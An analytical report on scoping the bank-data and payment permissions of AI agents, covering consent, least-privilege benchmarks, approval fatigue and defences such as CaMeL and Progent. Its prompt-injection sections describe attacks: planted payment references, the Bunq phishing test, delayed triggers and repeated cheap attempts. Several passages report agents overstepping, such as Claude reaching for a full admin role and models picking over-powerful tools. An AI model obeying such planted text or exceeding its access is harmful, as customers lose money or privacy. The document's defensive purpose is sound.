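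The assistant could be wrong about what it needs. In the UK it could start with direct debits, which have their own permission code. These would probably show any insurance the customer pays for monthly, though not an annual premium paid by card. Even the full history would show only what the customer pays. To judge whether that is too much, the assistant needs the policy documents and quotes from other insurers, which the bank doesn't have. A designer shouldn't treat an agent's request for more data as evidence that the task requires it.

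### Multi-purpose apps had this problem first

Banks dealt with broad permission requests before agents arrived. FDX acknowledges that a company whose app has several features may request every permission any of them might need, even if a customer uses only one or two. If the consent model could work for those apps, perhaps it can work for agents too.

FDX describes an agent's purpose as "emergent" as well as broad. The developer of a multi-purpose app can list its features and match permissions to each one, but nobody can write that list for an agent because the user's questions define its purpose during use. That purpose may change in ways that neither the developer nor the user expected when the user gave consent.

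This argument is more convincing about purposes than about data. A customer can ask an unlimited number of questions, but every question about the account draws on some combination of a UK bank's short list of reading permissions. FDX itself points out that an agent's requests to the bank are still ordinary, structured ones, even though a language model decides which to send. The bank can therefore enforce a permission as well as before. It is harder to decide whether the company should have the permission at all, because data protection rules require comparing the data with the service, and the service keeps changing.

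A change of purpose can also change which financial rules apply. The FCA published its expectations for agentic AI in November 2026. According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), some products may need authorisation at launch, while others may come to need it as they evolve. An assistant that began by explaining insurance bills and later started arranging loans could need authorisation even if its developer had launched nothing new.

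### When the agent renews or widens consent

An expiry date gives the customer a reason to reconsider. In FDX's other example, the consumer tells an assistant to keep an account connected, and the assistant removes that reason by approving the renewal itself. By the end of the example, three years have passed since the consumer's only instruction. The American rule now on hold would limit authorisation to a year, but an assistant that renewed it every year would make the access permanent.

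Renewing consent is less risky than widening it. After a renewal, the app can read the same kinds of data as before, and a customer who still uses the service would probably have agreed. If the app asks to add investment accounts, the agent has to guess how the customer would answer a question they have never considered. A designer might let an agent renew a balance-only permission once or twice, as long as the customer is notified and can cancel. The agent shouldn't be able to approve access to any additional data.

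A bank can stop an agent from approving a step only if the bank controls that step. In the UK, customers confirm their continuing consent with the company that reads their data. If that company also runs the assistant, it could end up both requesting consent and giving it.

FDX accepts that a single "yes" may not be enough for a relationship that lasts years, but it warns that asking customers about every background action would cause consent fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to the requests.

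### Testing the Mills Review's objection

With one approval, the household's electricity mandate, a variable recurring payment, covers a year of bills. This is a counterexample to Mills's view that open-banking consent "cannot accommodate an agent acting over days or weeks".

Mills also sets a more useful test. A company must be able to show that the agent's action falls within a "valid, live and properly scoped" delegation of authority. The electricity mandate passes because the bank knows whether it is still in force and checks each payment against its limits.

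The test is harder to pass when a job involves several companies. Suppose the agent finds a cheaper electricity supplier. To switch, it has to apply to the new supplier, accept a contract, set up new payments, and stop the old ones. The bank's consent record covers only payments to the old supplier. The new supplier can't consult that record, and the record wouldn't show whether the customer let the agent sign a contract. Payment Expert (2026) likewise describes the existing provisions for standing payments as a "partial framework" and their application to an agent that acts in several contexts as an open question.

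Mills's objection therefore holds for how much an agent's work covers, but not for how long it lasts. Unclear liability makes the problem worse. Mills expects that a company unable to tell who would bear a loss caused by someone else's agent will ask the customer to confirm each step. If a task involves five such companies, the customer could get five sets of requests after authorising the whole job.

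### Why an agent can't authenticate as the customer

*What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like*, from the law firm Pinsent Masons, points out that an agent can't provide a fingerprint for strong customer authentication. An agent with access to the customer's password and codes might still pass the check, but it would give the bank false evidence that the customer was present. Designers should prevent agents from passing the check this way.

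Pinsent Masons suggests that regulators could introduce delegated credentials instead. The customer would link to the agent and generate a token with a time limit and a defined scope, and the agent would present the token for later transactions. The questions would then be whether the customer authorised the agent to act within certain limits and whether each transaction stays within them. A customer who gives an agent £100 a month to spend has approved the budget, but not any particular purchase.

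A variable recurring payment already works much like this between one bank and one payment company. Other companies, such as the new electricity supplier, could also check a standard credential, which could identify the agent as well as the company that runs it. The credential still wouldn't show whether a purchase was sensible. Without a person approving each payment, the limits would matter more, because anyone who took control of the agent could spend up to them.

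The UK government has committed to revoking the authentication provisions in the Payment Services Regulations so that the FCA can write rules that focus more on outcomes, according to another law firm, A&O Shearman. The government found that strong customer authentication had reduced fraud but caused customers too much inconvenience. It is also consulting on modernising payments law more widely, and Freshfields reports that authentication is one of two main topics in the consultation's questions about agents. Until new rules arrive, designers should assume that a person has to complete the check.

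### Four responses to a new need

When a customer's question goes beyond the agent's permissions, the designer has four main options.

| Response | What happens with the insurance question | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for everything at the start | The agent already has the data | The agent holds access that it may never need |
| Ask again at each new need | The customer approves another permission | Interruptions, and approval becomes a habit |
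| Get a broad statement of intent | The agent treats the question as part of "help me spend less" | Someone has to interpret the statement |
| Issue a short-lived permission for each task | The agent can read the relevant payments for a day | Someone or something has to choose the right permission |

### Asking for everything at the start

Requesting every permission at once is convenient, and it would do less harm if agents used only the ones they needed. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using 544 simulated tasks. Each task offered a model three narrow tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could do the job. Six of the 11 models used a more powerful tool unnecessarily in over 30% of tasks. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in under 10%.

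The models showed less restraint when the narrow tools failed temporarily. The tests simulated errors, such as failed connections, that had nothing to do with permissions. GPT-5.2 went straight to a more powerful tool in only five tasks, but it switched to a more powerful tool in 13 tasks after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two.

Bank connections sometimes fail. If a balance request timed out, an agent with wider access might read the transactions instead, because they can include a running balance. It would then see months of spending to find one figure.

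Newer models did worse on a different test. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on choosing among 20 overlapping "skills", which are written instructions for a type of task, in email, online shopping or file management. The models weren't told to choose the narrowest skill that would do. Failure rates ran from 35.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 52.7% for GPT-5.4, and in nearly all the failures the model chose a skill with too much power. When the researchers assigned the skill and the models picked tools within it, between 45.2% and 66.6% of attempts failed. The tool figures may exaggerate the problem, because the benchmark counts any tool outside its reference answer as excessive, even one that is no more powerful.

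The two tests probably differ because of convenience. Yang and colleagues set tasks that a single narrow tool could always complete, whereas the broader option in *FORTIS* was often quicker or required fewer details from the model. If models are more restrained when the narrow option is easy, a designer should provide a tool that returns the balance in one step, so the agent has less reason to use a broader one.

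Neither test involved banking, but a similar mistake has happened in real work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which someone at the company asked its model Claude to set up read-only access to billing. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, and a separate automated check stopped it.

In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model to use only the authority a task required. In a study of 400 tasks, this training reduced the rate of excessive use by about seven percentage points. They recommend using it alongside permission checks, not instead of them.

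### Asking again at each new need

Most of the evidence on approval fatigue comes from programming, where an agent may ask for permission to run dozens of commands in a session. Anthropic reports that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one ordinary request became a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after testers had seen 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

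Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers had no files of their own at risk, and people might be more careful with their own bank accounts. Still, the decline over a session suggests that each extra request makes the next one a weaker safeguard.

Some users switch the requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents damaged or exposed files. In 80 of them, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the user saw a request that didn't make clear what the command would do.

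Software also shouldn't assume that someone who has approved ten requests would approve the eleventh. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a settled preference. They also recommend letting users indicate whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach. A customer who refuses to share transactions probably doesn't want the agent to ask for bank statements next.

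Open-banking requests are more disruptive because each new consent sends the customer to the bank's app to authenticate, but they are also less frequent. A household might see a few a month rather than dozens an hour. Impatience may be a greater danger than fatigue. FDX warns that agents may go back to logging in with customers' passwords if the official route can't keep up with the agents' changing needs.

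One way to reduce fatigue, listed in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), is to ask users to approve a plan instead of each step. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. They seem to read the plans, though they may often reject one because they prefer another method rather than because they have spotted a danger. For the insurance question, the agent could make one request that states which payments it will read, how far back it will look and when its access will end.

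### Granting a broad statement of intent

A customer could instead authorise a goal, such as "help me spend less", and let the agent work out what that requires. FDX calls this an "intent mandate" and asks how to prevent agents from requesting too much or acting on a purpose the customer never had.

Agarwal, of the agent-payments company Skyfire, told an FDX webinar that such mandates can be "dubious". Their meaning blurs over a long conversation, and the customer may understand them differently from the company receiving the request. Soffio, of the identity company Prove, suggested treating intent as a stage before consent. A customer could then discuss their spending freely, but the software would have to mark when the discussion became an authorised action.

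Rules set in advance are more precise than a goal, but even they may not stop an agent from overreaching. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, including reading recent bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group approved or refused each action. A second decided only on actions that an AI reviewer had flagged. The third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and accessing private information.

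The people who set rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions, about 40%. Those who decided on every action blocked 60%, and those with the AI reviewer blocked 54%. People set 81% of their rules to "ask", so the rules decided little on their own. When the agent did ask, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. The AI reviewer had flagged all seven unrequested actions, so the ones that got through in that group did so because people approved them.

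When the agent asked to read bank transactions, 35% of the people who decided on every action said yes. Among those with rules, 65% of the people who saw the request said yes, but this exaggerates the difference, because ten people had already chosen "never" and didn't see it. Across the whole group with rules, the agent read the transactions in 17 of 35 cases, or 49%.

Some people may have given these approvals because they changed their minds. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task didn't require it, but someone planning a trip might welcome help with the budget. Yan also separately recruited some of the people who set rules, after the initial random assignment. The study still gives little support for relying on a general instruction, and a bank would find "help me spend less" much harder to enforce than "never read my transactions".

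### Issuing a short-lived permission for each task

A short-lived permission gives the agent access only while it carries out a task. The customer doesn't have to predict every future question, and a mistake on one task doesn't leave the agent with extra access for the next.

The difficulty is choosing the permission. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes PAuth, a system that derives the permission from the user's request in ordinary language. But the request may be ambiguous, and someone who manipulates its wording may obtain a broader permission than the user intended. The results from *FORTIS* are another reason for caution, because a model that picks an unnecessarily powerful skill would probably also make its permissions too broad if it wrote them itself.

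Existing designs haven't solved this. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems for letting users control what agents may do, and found none that fully combined low user effort, formally defined rules and predictable enforcement. The five commercial agents it tested, from two companies, tended either to ask the user often or to rely on an automatic reviewer that users could barely see or control.

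Under open banking, each short-lived permission normally needs a fresh consent. If the bank supports it, a company could avoid this by obtaining one broad consent and giving the agent a narrower token for each task. The customer would approve fewer requests, but the bank would no longer guard against the company's software issuing the wrong token.

A fixed menu of permissions would be safer than letting the agent write its own. For the insurance question, an ordinary program could offer the agent either the customer's direct debits or 13 months of detailed outgoing payments, with access lasting one day. The agent would propose one, and the customer would approve it at the bank. Even if the agent chose badly, it could get no more data than the wider option allows.

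The menu would have to grow as customers asked new questions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends judging such systems not only by the attacks they prevent but also by how often they wrongly refuse access, how long they take and how much effort they require from the user. A designer should track wrongful refusals especially closely, because a customer whose agent keeps failing at reasonable tasks may give it their bank password instead.

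## When reading can trigger paying

Anyone who knows a customer's account details can send them a penny and write a message in the payment reference. If an AI agent later reads the customer's transactions, it reads that message too. The message could be a prompt injection, which is text that someone plants in the hope that an AI agent will read it and treat it as an instruction.

A balance is only a number, so a stranger can't hide an instruction in it. Withholding transaction data protects the customer's privacy and also keeps text written by strangers away from the agent.

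Permissions that are fairly safe separately can be dangerous together. An agent that reads transactions may come across an instruction to send money, but it can't obey without permission to pay. An agent that can pay but reads only balances is much less likely to see such an instruction. If an agent has both permissions, it can receive the instruction and carry it out. FDX calls the step from reading data to taking action the "actuation boundary".

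### Two cases at banks

Bunq, a European digital bank with more than 20 million customers, has an AI assistant that answers customers' questions about their accounts. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a test in which they sent €0.02 to an account with a specially written payment description. When the account holder asked an ordinary question about recent transactions, the assistant displayed a phishing message that looked like a request from the bank to log in again.

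The message appeared in the bank's app and could mention real transactions, so a customer would have little reason to doubt it. The assistant had filters against hostile text, but the description looked harmless by itself. Blue41, the security company that ran the test, says filters need support from other controls. It sells one such control, monitoring software, but the failure it found is still good evidence. Blue41 discussed several fixes with the bank, including showing the assistant fewer transaction fields and restricting links, and reports that the bank's changes solved the problem.

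Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a flaw at another bank, since fixed, that could let an attacker take over a customer's banking session when the customer asked the chatbot to list transactions. The researchers typed some of the instructions themselves when they demonstrated the attack with bank transfers.

Both cases were tests by security researchers, and neither report mentions any customer losing money. The Bunq attack targeted the customer, so it didn't need permission to pay, and limits on payments would not have stopped it.

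### How far a balance protects an agent

An attacker can change an account's balance without write access, by sending money to it. If an agent moves everything above £1,000 into savings, an attacker who sends £50 can cause it to move £50 more. But this only triggers an action that the customer has already approved, and the attacker gains nothing.

The larger gap is that agents read more than bank data. An agent that pays bills may also read emails and suppliers' websites, where anyone can write at length. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks an agent to answer overnight emails and finds that it has shared their bank statements. Limiting an agent's bank access to balances protects it from prompt injection only if its other sources are equally restricted.

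Withholding all transactions can also be stricter than necessary. Limiting the agent to the UK's basic transaction permission doesn't help, because that permission includes payment references. Limiting it to outgoing payments helps more, because a stranger can send money to someone's account but normally can't make a payment from it. The household's search for savings covers only outgoing payments, so it wouldn't include a penny sent by a stranger. Shops and companies that collect direct debits still supply some of the text, but the customer must have paid them first.

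A designer can also remove the text before the agent sees it. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) tests a defence that extracts the data an agent needs from a tool's reply. With bank data, an ordinary program can do much of the extraction, because amounts and dates have their own fields. For the savings search, it could match each merchant's name against a list of known companies and pass on only the name from the list. The agent might miss a subscription to a company that isn't on the list, but it would read no text from outside.

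### Which combinations are dangerous

According to SRLabs' *AI Security*, prompt injection needs three things to cause damage: private data, untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Blue41 objects that this covers only the theft of information. An agent that can make payments can also cause harm without revealing any data. Payments to new payees are especially risky because they can send an attacker both money and, in the payment reference, some of the customer's data.

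The table shows what a successful injection could cost the household from the earlier example, whose agent can pay an electricity supplier up to £180 a month. Payments are unattended unless noted otherwise.

| Combination | Where hostile text could come from | What a successful injection could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Balance with capped payments to a named payee | Not from the bank's data | Up to £180 a month, paid to the real supplier |
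| Balance with open web access | Web pages | The attacker learns the balance |
| Transactions alone | References and merchant names | A false answer or a phishing message |
| Transactions with transfers between own accounts | References and merchant names | The same, plus missed bills or overdraft charges |
| Transactions with capped payments to a named payee | References and merchant names | A phishing message, plus up to £180 a month to the real supplier |
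| Transactions with open web access | References, merchant names and web pages | The attacker gets the customer's spending history |
| Transactions with payments to any payee, each approved | References and merchant names | Whatever the customer approves by mistake |
| Transactions with payments to any payee | References and merchant names | All the money the consent or account allows, possibly including the overdraft, and some of the spending history |
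| Email with payments to any payee | Emails and attached bills | All the money the consent or account allows, and private emails |
| Any reading with power to change passwords or permissions | Whatever the agent reads | Control of the account |

These costs apply only if the bank or other software outside the agent enforces the limits, since an injection could override a limit that exists only in the agent's instructions.

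An agent can be tricked into making a payment even if it never has permission to read transactions and permission to pay at the same time. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, point out that an attacker could inject an instruction to wait until a later task gives the agent the tools the attack needs. If the household's agent reads a transaction containing such an instruction on Monday and keeps it in memory, the agent could act on it when its payment permission starts on Friday, even if its reading permission has expired. A designer should therefore start each paying task with an empty memory or use a separate agent for it.

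### What tests on banking tasks show

AgentDojo is a set of simulated workplaces and services for testing agents against prompt injection. Its bank has 11 tools, 16 tasks for the agent (such as paying a bill) and nine goals for an attacker (such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account). Software checks the accounts afterwards to see whether the agent completed its task and whether the attacker succeeded.

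In 2024, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker models that started following an attacker's instructions often failed to complete them.

Debenedetti and colleagues also tested a simple defence called a tool filter. Before reading any outside data, the model chooses the tools it needs for the task, and the software removes the rest. Across all of AgentDojo's settings, this cut the success rate of attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o to 7.5%. It worked because many tasks need only tools for reading, while the attacks need tools that send or change something. The filter can't help when the task's own tools are enough for the attack, as they were in 17% of the test cases. For example, an agent that has to pay a bill keeps the payment tool, which an attack could then use to steal money.

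Some newer models resist attacks much better than GPT-4o, but not all do. In *ATrust* (2026), attacks on undefended agents in the banking tasks succeeded 62.5% of the time against GPT-4o but 8.3% of the time against Kimi-K2.5, which also completed more of the ordinary tasks. Attacks succeeded 70.1% of the time against Qwen3-Coder, which is also newer than GPT-4o.

There seem to be no published banking results for the strongest current models. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded more often through tools and external content than through chat. An agent could receive bank data through connectors, which link the model to outside services, or through function calls, the general method by which a model uses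 software tools. The security company NeuralTrust notes that Sol scored a perfect 1.000 for robustness on connectors but 0.910 on function calls.

Attackers can also succeed through repeated attempts. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) found that an undefended agent became more vulnerable as attackers got more chances to adjust their text. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on a single attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. With safeguards, 57.1% still succeeded within 200 attempts.

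If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, about 98% of attacks would have succeeded within 20 attempts, so some attacks evidently failed no matter how often they were repeated. In a restricted coding environment, the model resisted all 200 attempts. Current models may do better in both settings, but an attacker could make 200 attempts against a bank account for €4 by sending transfers of €0.02 each.

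### Separating the reader from the payer

Some defences accept that hostile text may fool a model and limit what happens next. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and other researchers published in 2025, divides the work between two models. Suppose the customer asks an agent to pay the latest electricity bill in their inbox:

1. A "privileged" model sees the customer's request but not the emails. It writes a short program that finds the bill, extracts the amount and pays the supplier.
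2. A "quarantined" model reads the bill and returns the amount. It has no tools, so it can't send money or messages.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps a record of where each value came from. Here, the payee came from the customer and the amount came from an email.
4. Before paying, the software checks a policy. It might require that the payee come from the customer and that an amount from an email not exceed £180.

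If the email contains an instruction to pay someone else, it may mislead the quarantined model, but the model can't act on it because the program has no step for paying anyone except the supplier.

An attacker could instead supply false data, such as an inflated amount. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested this kind of attack, which succeeded 49.1% of the time without a defence. Dividing the work between two models reduced that to 25.0%, and tracking the data's origins with CaMeL's normal policies reduced it only slightly further, to 23.1%.

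A strict version of CaMeL stopped every attack. It also tracks indirect influence, such as when an email determines which of two payments the program makes without supplying the payee. According to the study, writing a complete set of policies would be much harder in real use than in a test.

### Checking each action against rules

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) keeps a single agent and places a software check between it and its tools. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its inputs. The household's rule could allow a payment if the payee is Example Energy and the amount is at most £180. The software blocks any action that no rule allows, and it does so without using a language model.

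A language model writes the rules for each task, because a person couldn't write them for every request. It writes them from the customer's request, before the agent has read any outside text. As the agent learns more, the model can propose changes to the rules, which gives an attacker another chance to influence the model.

Progent deals with this by comparing the old and new rules mathematically. Let A(P) be the set of actions that a policy P allows. A change from P to P′ is a narrowing if

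A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that the old policy already allowed everything the new one allows. Reducing the £180 limit to £150 is a narrowing. Reducing it to £150 but allowing any payee is an expansion, because the agent could now pay a stranger. The software applies narrowings automatically, while expansions need approval. Only 6% of the changes in the AgentDojo tests were expansions.

Unlike Rich Authorization Requests, Progent has a general method for this comparison, because all its rules use one small language with fixed meanings. Banks could probably do the same if they adopted a common vocabulary for payment limits.

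With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate across AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% without reducing the number of completed tasks. Every expansion in this test was approved automatically, to represent a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules and expansions, no attacks succeeded. Real customers would probably be less thorough than this reviewer, since people in the approval-fatigue experiments approved many requests they should have refused.

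*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that people make mistakes when they write such rules by hand, and that hostile text could lead the update mechanism to relax them. Requiring approval before the mechanism relaxes a rule protects the customer only if the approver rejects harmful changes.

Progent also doesn't control what the agent tells the customer, so it wouldn't have stopped the phishing message at Bunq. Its rules apply to each action separately, so a household that used it would still need the bank to enforce the monthly total.

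### The cost in completed tasks

*Kairos* (2026) and *The Same Zero* (2026) tested several defences on AgentDojo's banking tasks. "Prompt hardening" in the table means giving the model stronger instructions to resist attacks. The two studies used different models and attacks, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

| Defence | Study | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed during attacks |
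|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | *Kairos* | 0% | 36.1% |
| Progent | *Kairos* | 9.7% | 72.2% |
| Tool filter | *The Same Zero* | 0% | 25.0% |
| Prompt hardening | *The Same Zero* | 1.9% | 87.7% |

Progent did much worse here than in the tests by Shi and colleagues. The models and set-up differed, but banking is also a hard case, because a rule that only allows the payment tool lets the thief use it too. To be safe, the rule has to specify the payee.

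CaMeL's safety greatly limits what it can do. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found that CaMeL completed only 18 of 48 attempts at banking tasks with its policies switched on, because they made many tasks impossible. For example, to pay a bill that contains the payee's account number, the agent has to take the payee from untrusted text, which is also what a forger wants it to do.

The household mostly avoids this conflict because the customer names the electricity supplier when setting up the mandate. The benchmark therefore probably overstates how much strict policies would hinder an agent that pays only known companies. It is a better guide for an agent that has to pay whoever sends a bill.

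*The LLMbda Calculus* also presents a successor, Randori, which tracks the origin of data but completes roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL. Part of the improvement comes from "endorsement", a step that marks a piece of untrusted data as acceptable for a particular use. For a bank payment, the customer could endorse a new account number after checking it with the supplier by phone. If they endorsed it without checking, they would lose the protection.

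Another successor to CaMeL, *CapLite* (2026), is designed for small models, which could run on a customer's own phone and keep bank data off other companies' computers. The paper found that CaMeL worked poorly with small models. Across the 15 it tested, an average of 0.14% of attacks succeeded, but the agents completed only 27.2% of tasks while under attack. CapLite uses a separate reader that can request data but not change anything, and it doesn't rely on a small model to write the security rules.

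*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the design to agents that operate a computer screen, as an agent using a bank's website would. Agents completed between 65.0% and 68.3% of tasks at least once in five attempts, depending on the model. An agent that needs several attempts at a payment could pay the wrong person or pay twice, though the same success rate might be good enough for editing a document. Even if attackers can't add a step to the plan, they may be able to steer the agent towards the wrong one of its planned options.

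Actions other than payments also need rules. One defence in *The Same Zero* reduced completed tasks by 6.9 percentage points and let through only three attacks. In all three, the agent changed the customer's password. A designer who limits payments but not password changes leaves a way around the payment limits.

### Whether better models make the limits unnecessary

The case for relying on the model is stronger than it was in 2024. In *ATrust*'s banking tests, where lower results are better, the best result is far below GPT-4o's, and OpenAI has reported further progress since. Payment limits also make agents refuse some reasonable jobs. A well-trained model can help where payment limits can't, for example by ignoring a false message in a transaction description instead of repeating it to the customer.

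A low success rate in one test doesn't guarantee a low rate in another. The prompt hardening in *The Same Zero* stopped every attack in the researchers' own tests, but let through 1.9% on the full set of AgentDojo banking tasks. The earlier result depended on how the model happened to respond to those particular attacks. If the bank instead allows payments only to the electricity supplier, it will block a payment to anyone else no matter what the attacker writes.

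Even a very low success rate may be too high if an attack can reach many people. Suppose a criminal spends £10,000 sending a penny to each of a million customers whose agents read their transactions, with hostile instructions in the payment reference, and 0.1% of the attacks succeed. If the agents can pay anyone and each victim loses £2,000, the criminal collects £2 million from 1,000 people. If the agents can pay only each customer's electricity supplier, up to £180 a month, the criminal collects nothing. Those 1,000 people overpay their suppliers by at most £180,000 in total in the first month.

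The fixed payee therefore limits the loss and also removes most of the reason to attack. The cap matters more when the payee is dishonest or the customer approved a fraudster's account at the start. Both protections work even if the 0.1% estimate is far too low.

Criminals appear to have begun trying this. PowerDMARC, an email-security company, says researchers found hidden text online designed to make a payment-capable assistant send $5,000. It doesn't say whether any assistant did so. A bank enforcing the household's mandate would refuse that payment even if the agent were fooled, so there would be no dispute over who should refund it.

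A fixed list of payees can't cover every payment people want an agent to make. Someone who hires a plumber has to pay a new account, and a cap low enough to make a mistake harmless may be too low for the bill. For these payments, the customer depends on the model's resistance to instructions planted in what it reads and on their own care in approving the payment. Better training is therefore most valuable for payments to new payees, but it doesn't justify removing limits on bills that go to the same company every month.

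For the household, the agent that looks for savings shouldn't hold a payment token or be able to send instructions to the agent that pays. It can give the customer a list of subscriptions to consider cancelling. If the customer then wants to pay a new company, they should get the account details directly from that company, because text in a transaction record could have influenced anything the agent suggests.

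## Checking that the limits hold and withdrawing them

The household's agent should read one balance a day, see outgoing transactions for a week and pay one electricity supplier up to £180 a month. A designer or auditor can check these limits in five steps.

### Step 1: Look for ways round the permissions

An agent that logs in with the customer's password can do whatever the customer can do on the bank's website, so no permission tier applies to it. It can view every account, read years of transactions and try to add a payee.

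FDX's *Agentic AI, Open Finance, & Technical Standards* gives the example of a consumer who hands an AI assistant their username and password and asks it to "keep track of all my finances". The assistant logs in and copies transactions off the screen. Older screen scraping relied on scripts that companies struggled to maintain and many banks blocked. An AI agent can adapt to a redesigned page, and it may run on the customer's own device, where the bank can't easily tell its session from the customer's. The bank may also have no company to hold responsible if the agent goes too far.

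American banks appear to be seeing this already. In *Scoop*, an Axios report, Madison Mills (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who say major banks have found third-party agents inside customers' accounts. The customers had generally shared their logins, which most banks forbid. Some agents contacted call centres or seemed to act independently of their users' instructions. Mills doesn't name the sources or give the number of cases. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not seen "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", although sources said it had begun blocking third-party agents.

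Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports an estimate that three large banks hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost them $47 billion a year, and an agent could move a customer's idle cash somewhere that pays more. But the security concern is still reasonable, and Citi addresses it by barring agents from logging in, while still letting customers share read-only data through certain open-banking providers.

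Some AI companies restrict their own products. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* says that Claude may not make purchases or financial transactions when it operates a web browser, whatever permissions the user has granted. Anthropic's guidance is less clear on whether Claude may open a bank's website. *Use Claude in Chrome safely* says Claude asks permission before visiting financial sites, while *Claude in Chrome troubleshooting* lists banking among the categories that Claude may block by default. An auditor should therefore test whether Claude can open one. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent blocked bank transfers when it came out in 2025, according to Trend Micro's *The Silent Leap*. These rules don't bind people who run open-source agents.

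An agent may also try to use more powerful access than its task needs. At Anthropic, for example, Claude tried to use a full administrator role to set up read-only access to billing.

Hiding the password from the agent only partly solves the problem. In one of Anthropic's integrations, the password manager 1Password fills in the login, so Claude never sees the password or the one-time code and cannot leak them. But after login, the agent is in the customer's session, and the bank applies no narrower limits to it than to the customer.

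An auditor should look for:

- saved passwords and browsers that are already logged in to the bank
- access to the email account or phone that receives codes and password-reset links
- card details saved in online shops
- other connected tools that can reach the same account.

The auditor should then ask an agent that is only allowed to see the balance a question it can't answer from the balance, such as which shop took £40 on Tuesday. A well-designed agent says it lacks permission or asks for more. An agent that opens the bank's website to find the answer has bypassed the limit on its access.

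### When the official route is too narrow

Customers and developers have more reason to use passwords if the official route can't do what they want. That route often can't make payments in North America, and in the EU it can't read investments, insurance and pensions because open-banking rights cover only payment accounts. *AI's Back Door to Finance* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the European Commission plans to withdraw a proposed regulation that would have extended access to those other products. Nolan expects large technology companies to get the data through commercial deals, while smaller ones may struggle. Some of the smaller companies' customers may share their passwords instead.

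FDX asks whether improving the official route would be a more lasting solution than trying to detect agents. It probably would, because customers who can connect an account in a minute have little reason to share a password. Designers who set narrow limits should therefore make it easy to request slightly more access.

### Step 2: Test the refusals

The auditor should send forbidden requests directly to the bank, using the agent's token, instead of asking the agent to try them. If the agent declines a request to read transactions, the refusal may have come from the language model, which might respond differently another time. A direct request shows whether the bank enforces the limit.

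Each forbidden request in the test needs an allowed one alongside it. If the token has expired or the bank's system is down, every request will fail, and a test of forbidden requests alone would seem to show that the limits hold.

| Tier | Should succeed | Must fail | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funds check | An approved amount | The balance, or an amount outside the approved list | An error with no answer about the money |
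| Balance | The current account's balance | Transactions, statements, saved payees, another account's balance, any payment | An error, usually 403, with no account data |
| Outgoing transactions | A recent purchase | Incoming payments, or purchases from before the agreed period | The reply leaves them out |
| Transfers between own accounts | A small transfer to the agreed account | A transfer to any other account | The bank rejects the order and no money moves |
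| Capped payments to a named payee | A small payment to the supplier | A payment above the cap, over the monthly total, to another payee or after the end date | The bank rejects the order and no money moves |
| Payments to a new payee | A payment the customer has approved | The same payment without approval, or with a new amount | No money moves |
| Changes to the permission | A change the customer makes | Any change the agent makes alone | The old limits still apply |

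A bank can withhold data without returning an error. In the UK, companies with basic permission request transactions in the same way as companies with detailed permission, and the bank leaves out the details that basic permission doesn't cover. The auditor therefore has to read the reply as well as its status code. To test a permission to see only outgoing payments, the auditor can send the account a penny with a distinctive reference, then check that neither the penny nor the reference appears in the reply.

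A bank also can't be expected to withhold individual pieces of data within a permission. Open Banking Limited explains that a company with a permission can see all the data it covers. For example, a company with detailed account permission will receive the account number even if its agent needs only the account name. To withhold the number from the agent, the company has to filter it out of the bank's reply first, and it needs to test that filter separately.

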